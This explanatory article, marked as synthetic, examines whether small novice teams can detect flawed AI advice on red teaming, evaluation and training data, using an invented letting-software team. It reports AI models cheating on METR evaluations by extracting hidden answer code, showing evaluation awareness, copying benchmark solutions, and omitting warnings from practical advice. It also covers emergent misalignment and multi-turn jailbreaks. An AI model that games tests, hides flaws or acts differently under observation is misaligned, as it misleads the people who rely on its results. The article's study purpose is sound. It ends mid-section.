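# Can inexperienced teams detect wrong AI advice on alignment practice?

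## What does it mean for a team to check AI advice on alignment work?

Alignment practice is the work of making an AI model behave as its developers intend and checking that it does. Much of it consists of attacking the model to find harmful behaviour before others do (red teaming), measuring its behaviour with tests (evaluation), and choosing the examples used to train and test it. Large AI companies employ specialists for these jobs. A small organisation that adapts somebody else's model usually has none, but it can ask a general-purpose AI system to plan the red teaming, interpret the test results and recommend examples. Some of that advice will be wrong but sound right. Can people without experience in alignment practice tell which advice is wrong?

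The concern here is that an AI system will make an honest mistake or make a result sound better than it is. Deliberate sabotage is a separate problem. There is little direct evidence on how well people check AI advice about alignment work. Most of what researchers know about people checking automated advice comes from medicine, programming and question answering, so applying it to alignment work requires inference.

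The example throughout is an invented team of five people at a company whose software helps letting agencies deal with tenants. They want to add a chat assistant, so they download an open model (one whose trained parameters anyone may copy and alter) and train it further on old correspondence between agencies and tenants. Two of them are software engineers, and the others design the interface, run customer support and manage the product. All five have read about alignment, but none has ever red-teamed anything. They ask a commercial AI system for advice and get three kinds.

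A *red-teaming plan* sets out how to attack the assistant. The AI system might propose 200 messages designed to make the assistant reveal another tenant's address or help turn away applicants of a certain nationality.

An *evaluation reading* is a conclusion drawn from test results. Suppose 4 of the 200 attacks succeed and the AI system concludes that the assistant is ready for customers. That conclusion is a reading, and it does not follow from the number alone. The count of 4 itself depends on who attacked, how they attacked, and the grader, which is the rule, person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the red team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds among the things that can change what red teaming finds, and warns that finding no risk does not show that the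 risk is low.

A *data decision* is a choice about what data to train or test the model on. For example, the AI system might recommend leaving angry complaints out of the training set so that the assistant stays polite.

### An answer, a plan, a finished job

The same AI system can answer a question, draft a plan, or carry the plan out, so what the team has to check varies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) orders these arrangements by the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the AI for help; a collaborator edits the AI's draft plan and splits the work with it; a consultant comments while the AI plans and works. In the last two roles, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises them, an approver has to step in only when the AI meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, and an observer watches while the AI makes every decision. Feng and colleagues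 argue that developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the system's ability, so even a very capable system can stop and ask before each action.

When the support lead asks the AI whether 4 successes in 200 is a lot, the team sees a claim in reply. The team also knows what it asked and what it left out, and it can reword the question and ask again.

A plan is harder to judge. The team can consider each listed step, but the list doesn't show which steps are missing. If real tenants write in long threads and the plan contains only single messages, all 200 lines may look sensible even though the plan omits threads.

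When the AI system carries out the plan, the team may see little more than a summary, such as "4 of 200 attacks succeeded." To produce that result, the system chose how to phrase each attack, what to count as a success and whether to repeat runs that crashed. Nobody on the team made these decisions about the product. Logs may exist, but the team has to know what to look for in them.

The form of the request can also change the advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models the same statistics about companies that had adopted AI, which showed a correlation but not its cause. The models named specific reasons for doubt in 91.7 to 100% of their answers, depending on the model, when asked to examine the data academically, but in 6.7 to 18.3% when asked for advice that a manager could present at a meeting. Among these practical requests, the models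 gave such reasons in 34 of 40 answers for the one scenario that asked "How should we judge this?" and in 1 of 200 for the five scenarios that asked for a recommendation or for help in explaining one.

That difference is very large, but the study is a working paper by one author, and one of the tested models also scored the answers. The author scored 50 answers blind and agreed with the model on 90% of them. Only one scenario was open, so it is hard to separate the effect of its wording from the effect of its subject. None of the scenarios concerned alignment. If the pattern carries over, a team that asks "what do these results show?" will see more warnings than one that asks "how do we present these results to the agencies?", and the second team will have no sign that anything is missing.

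### Novices, bias and reliance

Here, a novice is someone who knows the basic vocabulary of a field but lacks the experience to judge work in it. The five can follow every word of a red-teaming plan, but they haven't seen earlier plans that looked just as good and missed something. In the opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein distinguishes two problems: a user may not know what a good output looks like, and may not realise afterwards that a failure has happened. The essay, which credits three AI tools alongside its author, offers no data of its own, but the second problem deserves attention because a team that never learns of its failures cannot improve by practice.

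Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the system did not flag. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested for both errors in an experiment with 120 senior medical students. In some scenarios, the prescribing software failed to flag a dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one. The students missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of those cases, compared with 49.1% without software checks, and 64.3% of the false alarms led them to withhold the safe drug.

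The invented team would make an error of commission if it dropped the angry complaints because the AI system said to, even though the assistant needs them to learn how to respond to angry tenants. It would make an error of omission if it never tested long threads because the plan didn't mention them. Errors of omission are more likely with a plan than with a single answer, because people assume a plan lists everything that needs doing.

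Teams can miss errors through ignorance as well as bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission errors as following wrong AI advice while holding information that contradicts it. Lyell and colleagues' students could check the advice against the software's standard drug reference, which the experimenters had told them to use. A novice in red teaming may have neither contradicting information nor such a reference. The five could be alert, suspicious and hard-working and still approve a bad plan. Telling them to be more careful addresses bias but doesn't give them the knowledge they lack.

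Over-reliance means acting on AI advice that is wrong, whatever the cause. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pair to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term "appropriate reliance" for the middle ground, where a person can tell right advice from wrong and accepts or rejects it accordingly. Someone who always follows a very accurate system scores well without having that ability.

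Researchers often measure reliance by recording a person's own decision before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method and counts over-reliance only when a person who was right switches to the AI's wrong answer. This suits a doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind, but on many questions the five have no opinion until the AI system supplies one. If they then accept a wrong answer, they haven't switched from a correct one, so a measure like this would miss much of their over-reliance.

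The two mistakes may not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, treats over-reliance as the more serious one, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That argument assumes a decent fallback. The invented team has no established practice to return to, and if it rejects a sound red-teaming plan, the alternative may be no plan. So the claim that caution is safer is reasonable in a clinic but much weaker here.

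### Noticing, locating, repairing

To check advice, a team must be able to notice a problem, locate it, and repair it. The support lead may feel that the red-teaming plan is thin for a product that strangers will use all day. Someone must then work out that the weakness is the plan's reliance on single messages, and someone must write long, believable conversations that put the assistant under pressure.

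People can be good at one of these and poor at another. In *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), two doctors read clinical notes that each contained one planted error or none. About half the notes in the test set had an error. The doctors judged correctly whether a note had an error in 79.6% and 71.6% of cases, and scored 65.9% and 66.8% on identifying the faulty sentence. One doctor was much better at noticing errors than at locating them, while the other was only slightly better. Both knew that each note contained at most one error, which people reviewing a red-teaming plan can't assume.

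The hardest step in debugging a program is usually locating the bug. In *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, Hirsch and Hofer (2021) surveyed 102 programmers about bugs they had recently fixed and found that this step was harder than reproducing or fixing the bug. Beginners show a similar pattern. In *Debugging*, Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues (2008) watched 21 students, who found 70% of the bugs and repaired 97% of those they found.

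The five need help with more than finding the fault. A program with a bug often crashes or prints the wrong number, so the programmer knows from the start that something is wrong and can run the program again to test a repair. A mistaken reading of an evaluation gives no such signal. The assistant goes on sale, and the first sign of trouble may be a tenant's complaint months later. In alignment work, a novice might not notice the fault at all, and repair may be uncertain too, since a novice who rewrites a plan has no quick way to confirm that the new one is better.

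Noticing a problem is still very useful by itself, because a team that knows only that something is wrong can delay the launch and ask a specialist.

### How many errors get through

The detection rate is the share of wrong pieces of advice that the recipient recognises as wrong. It is tempting to judge a team by that figure alone, but the harm depends on two other quantities as well:

undetected errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

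As an example with invented numbers, suppose the five make 40 decisions based on AI advice before launch. If 10% of the advice is wrong and they catch 30% of the errors, they receive 4 wrong pieces of advice, catch 1.2 on average, and miss 2.8. Now suppose they switch to a better AI system, with 5% of its advice wrong, but become less watchful and catch only 10% of the errors. They receive 2 wrong pieces, catch 0.2 on average, and miss 1.8. They are better off because fewer errors get through, even though their detection rate has fallen by two thirds.

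Such a fall is plausible. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The errors that remain in a better system may also be the hardest to see.

| Case (invented numbers) | Decisions | Advice that is wrong | Wrong advice caught | Undetected errors |
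|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI system | 40 | 10% | 30% | 2.8 |
| Better system, less watchful team | 40 | 5% | 10% | 1.8 |
| First system, skilled checkers | 40 | 10% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Better system, twice the decisions | 80 | 5% | 10% | 3.6 |

The result for the five does not depend on the exact figures. Even if they had caught none of the better system's errors, 2.0 would have got through, still fewer than the 2.8 they missed with the first system. In general, halving the error rate must reduce the undetected errors of any team that was catching less than half of them, even if the team stops checking. A more skilled team can end up worse off. A team that caught 60% of the first system's errors let only 1.6 through, but would let 1.8 through with the better system if its detection rate fell to 10%.

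A better system can also lead a team to make more decisions. If the five double the scope of their project as a result, 3.6 errors get through, which cancels the improvement. The formula gives every error the same weight, so a clumsy attack message counts as much as omitting an entire category of attack. A system that no longer makes trivial mistakes but still makes serious ones can therefore look better in the table than it is.

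### What the formula leaves out

Whether 2.8 undetected errors is a good outcome depends on how many errors the five would have made alone. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) classifies reliance partly by whether the advice was better or worse than the answer the person would have reached unaided. The five would make 12 errors by themselves if they got 30% of the 40 decisions wrong, but only 2 if they got 5% wrong, in which case the advice made their results worse.

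The formula also leaves out correct advice that the team rejects. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much this can matter, using an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who override it one third of the time. At that same override rate, they can reach 100% accuracy if they reject only wrong advice, but they end at 33.3% if they reject only correct advice.

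The invented example can include both quantities. Of the first system's 40 pieces of advice, 36 are right. If the five reject 6 of those, along with the 1.2 wrong ones they catch, they must make 7.2 decisions themselves. At their unaided error rate of 30%, they get about 2.2 of these wrong. Adding the 2.8 pieces of wrong advice they miss gives about 5.0 errors, compared with 12 if they had worked without advice. A team with an unaided error rate of 5% that checked the advice equally well would make about 3.2 errors with it and 2 without it, so using the same AI system would leave that team worse off.

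The five cannot do any of this arithmetic from their own records. They can count their decisions and the times they rejected the AI system's advice, but to calculate the error rate or their own detection rate, they would have to know which advice was wrong. An error that nobody has noticed looks the same in their records as a good decision.

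## What do hard-to-see flaws in plans, evaluation results and data choices look like?

Advice can be wrong even if every sentence in it is true. A plan can leave out the attack that matters, a percentage can be calculated correctly from faulty grades, and training data can be as harmless as the AI system claims and still make the assistant worse. The letting-software team could encounter all three problems before its launch. These examples don't show how often real AI systems make such mistakes.

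### A perfect score on a fixed list

Suppose the AI system writes 100 attack messages, tells the team to send each one to the assistant in a fresh chat, and recommends launching if none succeeds. The team sends all 100 and counts no successful attacks.

The five would accept this because the list has sensible headings, such as private data and discrimination, and the team settled the pass mark before the test began. The two software engineers are also used to test suites in which 100 passes out of 100 means the code is ready to ship.

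Someone with experience would ask how unsafe the assistant could be and still pass. If each message succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The clean result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The upper bound after n clean tries is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean tries and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

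If the true failure rate is 2%, the assistant had about a 13% chance of showing no failures in 100 tests (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). After launch, 50 independent tries would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64), and one tenant could make that many in an evening. A stranger might then obtain a tenant's address from a product whose makers had told the letting agencies that testing found no failures.

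Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume 100 independent tries. An AI system that writes 100 messages in one go may repeat the same attack many times in different words. Lists made by researchers have this fault too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who had built or reused red-teaming datasets. One said that BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions, labels more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its entries reword the same one. Another described similar redundancy in AdvBench, a second well-known dataset. If the team's list holds ten versions each of ten attacks, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the team has made only 10 independent tries and the upper bound is 26%.

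The bound also doesn't apply to long conversations, which the list leaves out. An experienced red-teamer should spot that gap at once, yet 19 of the 22 practitioners worked with single messages and only 3 with conversations. One of those 3 explained that a model may refuse an openly dangerous request but give detailed instructions after several turns in which the user hides the purpose.

Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the split may differ in company red teams. Still, AI systems probably learn about red teaming partly from published datasets and papers. If most of that material is single messages, a general-purpose AI system will probably propose single messages too, and the plan will look professional because it resembles published work.

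### Attackers who learn from refusals

The 64% figure is based on the assumption that every attack has the same small chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. But people who want something from a chatbot read the refusal, change the wording and keep whatever got them closer. Some of them post what worked, so others can copy it without trial and error.

Safety against such people depends on the success rate of the best attack they can find, which may be far above the average. Suppose the messages on the list succeed 2% of the time, but a certain kind of slow, friendly conversation succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker who has discovered it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). The team could not have learned this from its test, because the list did not include that kind of conversation.

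*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of attacking one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with the same number of queries allowed for each. Fixed templates found 18 failures, and a program that kept altering its attacks based on earlier results found 47. Human experts found 12, though counting queries favours programs over people, who send fewer messages and think longer about each. Wei and colleagues designed the winning program and tested it on a single model, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. One would expect the program to beat fixed templates, since feedback lets it concentrate on weak points.

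### A grader that hides an improvement

The five also want to test the assistant on many ordinary conversations, and they can't read every reply. The AI system suggests using another language model to grade the replies. Practitioners do this too, including one interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues whose competition produced more than 2 million chats. Another interviewee warned that researchers adopt such graders with too little scrutiny.

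Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. The assistant truly fails 2% of the time. The team then retrains it, which cuts the true rate to 1%. For every 1,000 outputs, the expected results are:

| True failure rate | Failures caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 6.7% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 49.5 of 990 | 5.85% |

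Retraining halved the failures, but the AI system reads the two reports and concludes that it made little difference, so the team should drop it and try something else. This conclusion looks right because the reported rate did fall by only 0.85 percentage points.

An experienced evaluator would ask how many of the flags were false. In the first test, 49 of the 67 flags (73%) were. When failures are rare, even a small error rate on the many good outputs can produce more false flags than true ones. If the team follows the advice, it throws away a fix that worked and sells an assistant that fails twice as often as it needs to. It might also spend weeks trying to repair good outputs and end up teaching the assistant to refuse reasonable questions.

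The distortion has a simple form. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, and R the rate it reports. The reported rate combines correct flags with false ones:

R = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (R − f) / (s − f)

For the original assistant this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, and for the retrained one it is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01. The correction goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. It requires s > f, so the grader must be more likely to flag a failure than a good output.

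Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the equivalent for the share of correct answers and show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. With the team's grader, the reported failure rate is accurate only when the true rate p equals f / (1 − s + f), which is one third. The grader overstates failure rates below one third and understates those above it, so good systems look worse than they are, bad ones look better, and the differences between them look smaller.

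False flags also add noise. The team would need about 6,300 outputs from each version for a fall from 2% to 1% to exceed the usual 95% margin of error, compared with about 1,100 if the grader were perfect.

### Correcting the grader

The formula works only if the team knows s and f, and at low failure rates it is very sensitive to f. For the reported 6.7%, the corrected failure rate is 3.1% if the grader wrongly flags 4% of good outputs instead of 5%, and 0.8% if it wrongly flags 6%. At 7%, the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible. To estimate f to within one percentage point, the team would have to check about 1,800 good outputs by hand, and the corrected rate could still be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.1%.

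Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and the hand-checked examples. In one of their examples, about 200 hand-checked answers are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to compare two chatbots that are right half the time, but it is too wide to tell 1% from 2%. The problem gets worse with a less accurate grader, because the formula divides by s − f, which shrinks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply.

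The hand-checked outputs also have to resemble the outputs in the test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if the riskiest items are also the hardest to grade, error rates measured on a convenient sample, and any corrections based on them, will be misleading. The five might check 200 short replies because they are quick to read, while the grader makes most of its mistakes on long ones.

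A grader can also miss so many defects that its results leave nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that graded AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. On one dataset, it reported no defects. The paper concludes that a near-zero defect rate from such a grader is weak evidence of the true rate.

Suppose the grader behind the perfect score on the 100 messages caught only 20% of failures and never raised a false alarm. The team would still see "0 failures out of 100", but an assistant with a true failure rate of 2% would have had a 67% chance of getting that score, up from 13% with a grader that catches every failure. The upper bound on the true failure rate would be about 15%.

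### Results that turn on a judgement

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, but the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed often struggled to decide. Some had seen a model refuse a request and then comply with it in the same reply. One asked whether bomb-making instructions count as harmful if they are fictional and could not work. The five would face the same question if their assistant gave out an address that did not exist.

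A test of a leading model in June 2026 shows how much can depend on such decisions. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

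GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
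| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each treatment is defensible, but each has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, while counting it as a failure may understate its ability. Discarding the attempts assumes neither outcome, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

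If the five asked an AI system for the model's time horizon, the answer "11.3 hours" would accurately report the result of METR's standard method but still mislead them. Before using the figure, an experienced reader would look for the interval, the number of disputed runs and the rule for scoring them. A team that skipped this step might conclude that the model couldn't do much in a day unattended, and so supervise it too little on long jobs.

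The same post mentions evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than with customers, so a good score may reflect only its behaviour under test. The five could have this problem if every attack on their list came from a "Test Tenant" at "1 Example Street".

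### Flaws that experts missed

The history of two popular coding benchmarks suggests that experienced teams make these mistakes too. In SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, a model receives a problem from a real software project and writes code to solve it. Automatic tests then grade the code as pass or fail.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier version. Three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review of 138 problems in this set that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Many of the tests rejected working code, for example because it did not use a function name that the problem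 description never mentioned.

The 138 problems were the most likely to have flaws, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems are still about 16% of the 500 that had passed expert review. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents and a human reviewer together judged 27.4% of the tasks broken. Software engineers, five per task, judged 34.1% broken, and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Some tests were so strict that they rejected good code, while others checked so little that incomplete code could pass. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that checked too little, which the engineers found in 9.4% of tasks and the AI-assisted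 review found in 4.1%.

OpenAI has a reason to look for faults in these tests because its own models take them. But some faults raise scores and others lower them. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks had rejected every answer, no model could have scored above 70%. Some models must therefore have passed broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were too loose or because the models had found the expected answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' past changes.

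Between February and July, an AI system that told a five-person team to choose its coding model by SWE-bench Pro scores would have been repeating OpenAI's advice. The team could have checked the recommendation against a respected source and found the same advice there. It would then have chosen a model based partly on scores from faulty tasks, with no warning that anything was wrong.

### Harmless data, changed model

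For the data decision, suppose the AI system reads the old correspondence between agencies and tenants and finds no threats, slurs or dangerous instructions. It advises the team that no new safety test is needed, because the data are harmless and the open model's developer has already tested the model for safety.

Both facts may be true, and the five could confirm them by running a content filter and reading the developer's safety report. The conclusion also fits a common intuition that harmless data can't produce harmful behaviour. Someone who had trained models before would object that fine-tuning (further training) also changes a model's behaviour in ways the team doesn't intend, and that the developer tested the original model, which the team is no longer using.

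*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety behaviour, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones. The models of that time are long out of date, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) raises the same concern, citing several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely damaged safety. It adds that content filters offer no protection, since the examples contain nothing for them to catch.

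More recent results are less one-sided. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets, including school maths, science questions and reading comprehension. They then put 1,840 unsafe questions and requests to each model and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to count the harmful replies. These are some of the results for the versions that did best on the task they had trained for:

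| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | Yes/no reading questions | 9.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama-8B | Science questions with reasoning | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-4B | Maths word problems | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-4B | Multiple-choice science | 27.0% | 48.7% |

So harmless data made some models less safe and others safer. The 48.7% figure needs especially careful interpretation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies and found that models trained on multiple-choice questions had started to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The fine-tuning had changed the grader's false-alarm rate, so error rates measured on the original model would not have helped correct the score.

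The results also depended on the choice of test. After training on maths problems, Llama-8B scored as safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. An AI system that ran only one set could have confidently given the five an answer that the other set contradicted.

These models were small and tested only in English with one low-cost fine-tuning method, but a team of five would use a similar setup. Work on specialised models also shows mixed effects on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer and several others less safe, and argues that developers should always test safety after fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for measuring and repairing such changes, and also reports that they vary substantially between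 models and subjects.

The advice to skip the test was wrong, even though the fine-tuned assistant may turn out to be safe. The five would save time and money, but they would not know whether their assistant still refuses the requests the original refused.

### Narrow flaws with broad effects

A training set can also contain a flaw that a content filter is not designed to detect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the cause seems to be the intention that the examples imply rather than the code itself. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect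 was strongest in GPT-4o and one large open coding model and did not appear when the training code was secure.

This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers a partial explanation, which is that training on bad examples strengthens a persona the model could already adopt. The paper identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning and underlies the broad misbehaviour. Blocking this pattern during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced such answers.

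Other researchers have produced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists replications with bad medical advice and a case in which data as innocent as outdated bird names unexpectedly changed how a model presented itself.

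The equivalent in letting could be old letters in which some agencies told tenants, politely and wrongly, that they had no right to get their deposit back. A content filter would pass those letters, and so might a reader who didn't know the law. It's uncertain whether they would do more than teach the assistant bad law. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also cites an objection that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for normal training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. The team's archive would be such a mixture, with a few misleading letters among thousands of honest ones, so the effect would probably be weaker than in the experiments. None of those experiments used letters from letting agencies, and the five can't determine the effect by reading the archive more carefully.

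A team that decides to test could still choose the wrong test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) evaluated 104 combinations of model and training data, using both the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment and a broader set of measures. The two usually agreed. But one fine-tuned model scored zero on the standard questions despite a shift towards discrimination, and another scored zero despite a larger shift towards deception. For a product that answers questions from prospective tenants, discrimination may be the most important behaviour.

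### A test set that repeats the training data

The team also has to set some letters aside to check how well the assistant has learned. The AI system recommends shuffling the archive, training on 80% of it and testing on the rest. This is standard advice, and the team would find it in a textbook if they checked.

Shuffling is a problem here because letting agencies work from templates. The same letter about a broken boiler may appear 300 times with different names and dates, and shuffling will put some copies in the training set and others in the test set. On those letters, the test measures memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the test letters have a near-duplicate in the training set, and that the assistant answers 98% of these correctly but only 70% of the others. Its overall score is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%. A new agency with different templates would get an assistant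 that is right about 70% of the time.

Large developers also have trouble keeping training and test data apart. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified from memory, such as the exact human-written solution or specific details of the problem. Models that had seen a problem during training were also more likely to solve it. The benchmark uses public code, which many developers also train on.

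Red teaming can also lead to the same mistake. If an attack succeeds, the team may add it to the training data with a proper refusal and then rerun the original list of attacks. The results will probably look better, but they can't show whether the assistant has learned to resist that kind of attack or only to recognise those messages.

Someone who knew the archive and had made this mistake before would exclude all letters from some agencies from the training set and test on those letters. The score would drop from 86.8% to about 70%. The five could easily see that drop as a reason to go back to shuffling.

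## How often is AI help with this kind of work wrong?

There appears to be no published study of how often AI advice on red teaming, evaluation or training data is wrong, so the letting-software team's arithmetic still has to use invented error rates. Researchers have measured errors in related work: business advice, small programs, and machine-learning experiments that an AI system runs by itself. The error rates range from a few per cent to nearly every case, depending on the task and on what counts as an error.

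### Advice that leaves out the warning

The nearest measurement for AI advice, as opposed to work that an AI system carries out, is Okumura's experiment with business statistics. Its cases were built to need a warning, but 199 of 200 answers to requests for a recommendation or an explanation gave no specific reason for doubt. The recommendations themselves may still have been right, since a company may do well to adopt AI even if its evidence for doing so is poor.

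A second experiment followed each piece of practical advice with a one-sentence request that the model reconsider its judgement from the perspective of causal relationships. The models then gave a specific reason for doubt in 186 of the 207 cases where their first answer had lacked one. The share ranged from 71.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT 5.5, so the models could usually identify the problem but had left it out of their original advice.

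However, the follow-up sentence gives the model a large hint about which kind of flaw to look for, and only someone who already suspects a problem with causation would write it. The equivalent for the letting team's evaluation might be "reconsider this with the grader's false alarms in mind", which would not occur to a person who has never seen false alarms swamp a result.

### Programs that run

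The support lead may also ask an AI system for a finished tool, such as a script that pulls 500 old letters out of the archive. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each write three scripts for office jobs: one to collect product data from web pages, one to send emails from a template, and one to sort new files into folders. All nine scripts worked, but a review by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported security weaknesses in every one. For instance, the web-page scripts would fetch any address a user gave them, including addresses inside the company's own network.

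The finding that every script was vulnerable is weaker than it sounds. The review prompt asked for up to five common vulnerabilities per script, and Claude Code returned the maximum for all nine, 45 in total, so the counts don't distinguish dangerous scripts from untidy ones. After Claude Code merged duplicates, 17 kinds of weakness remained, including "dead code", meaning lines that never run. Kahn and Hastings did not confirm the findings by hand, and they generated each script only once. Their prompts were also more technical than most beginners' requests, naming programming libraries and a "CSS selector".

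Better evidence comes from an earlier study by Tihanyi and colleagues, which Kahn and Hastings cite. It used formal verification, a mathematical method of checking code, and found vulnerabilities in more than 62% of C programs written by nine language models. Those models are now old, and certain security mistakes are unusually easy to make in C. Still, both studies concern flaws that don't show up in a novice's usual test of a script, which is to run it and see whether it does the job.

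### Experiments with no one watching

The team could give an AI system the much larger job of training several versions of the assistant, testing them and reporting on the best. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that do this kind of work for machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each can take a research task, plan and run the experiments, and write a paper without human help.

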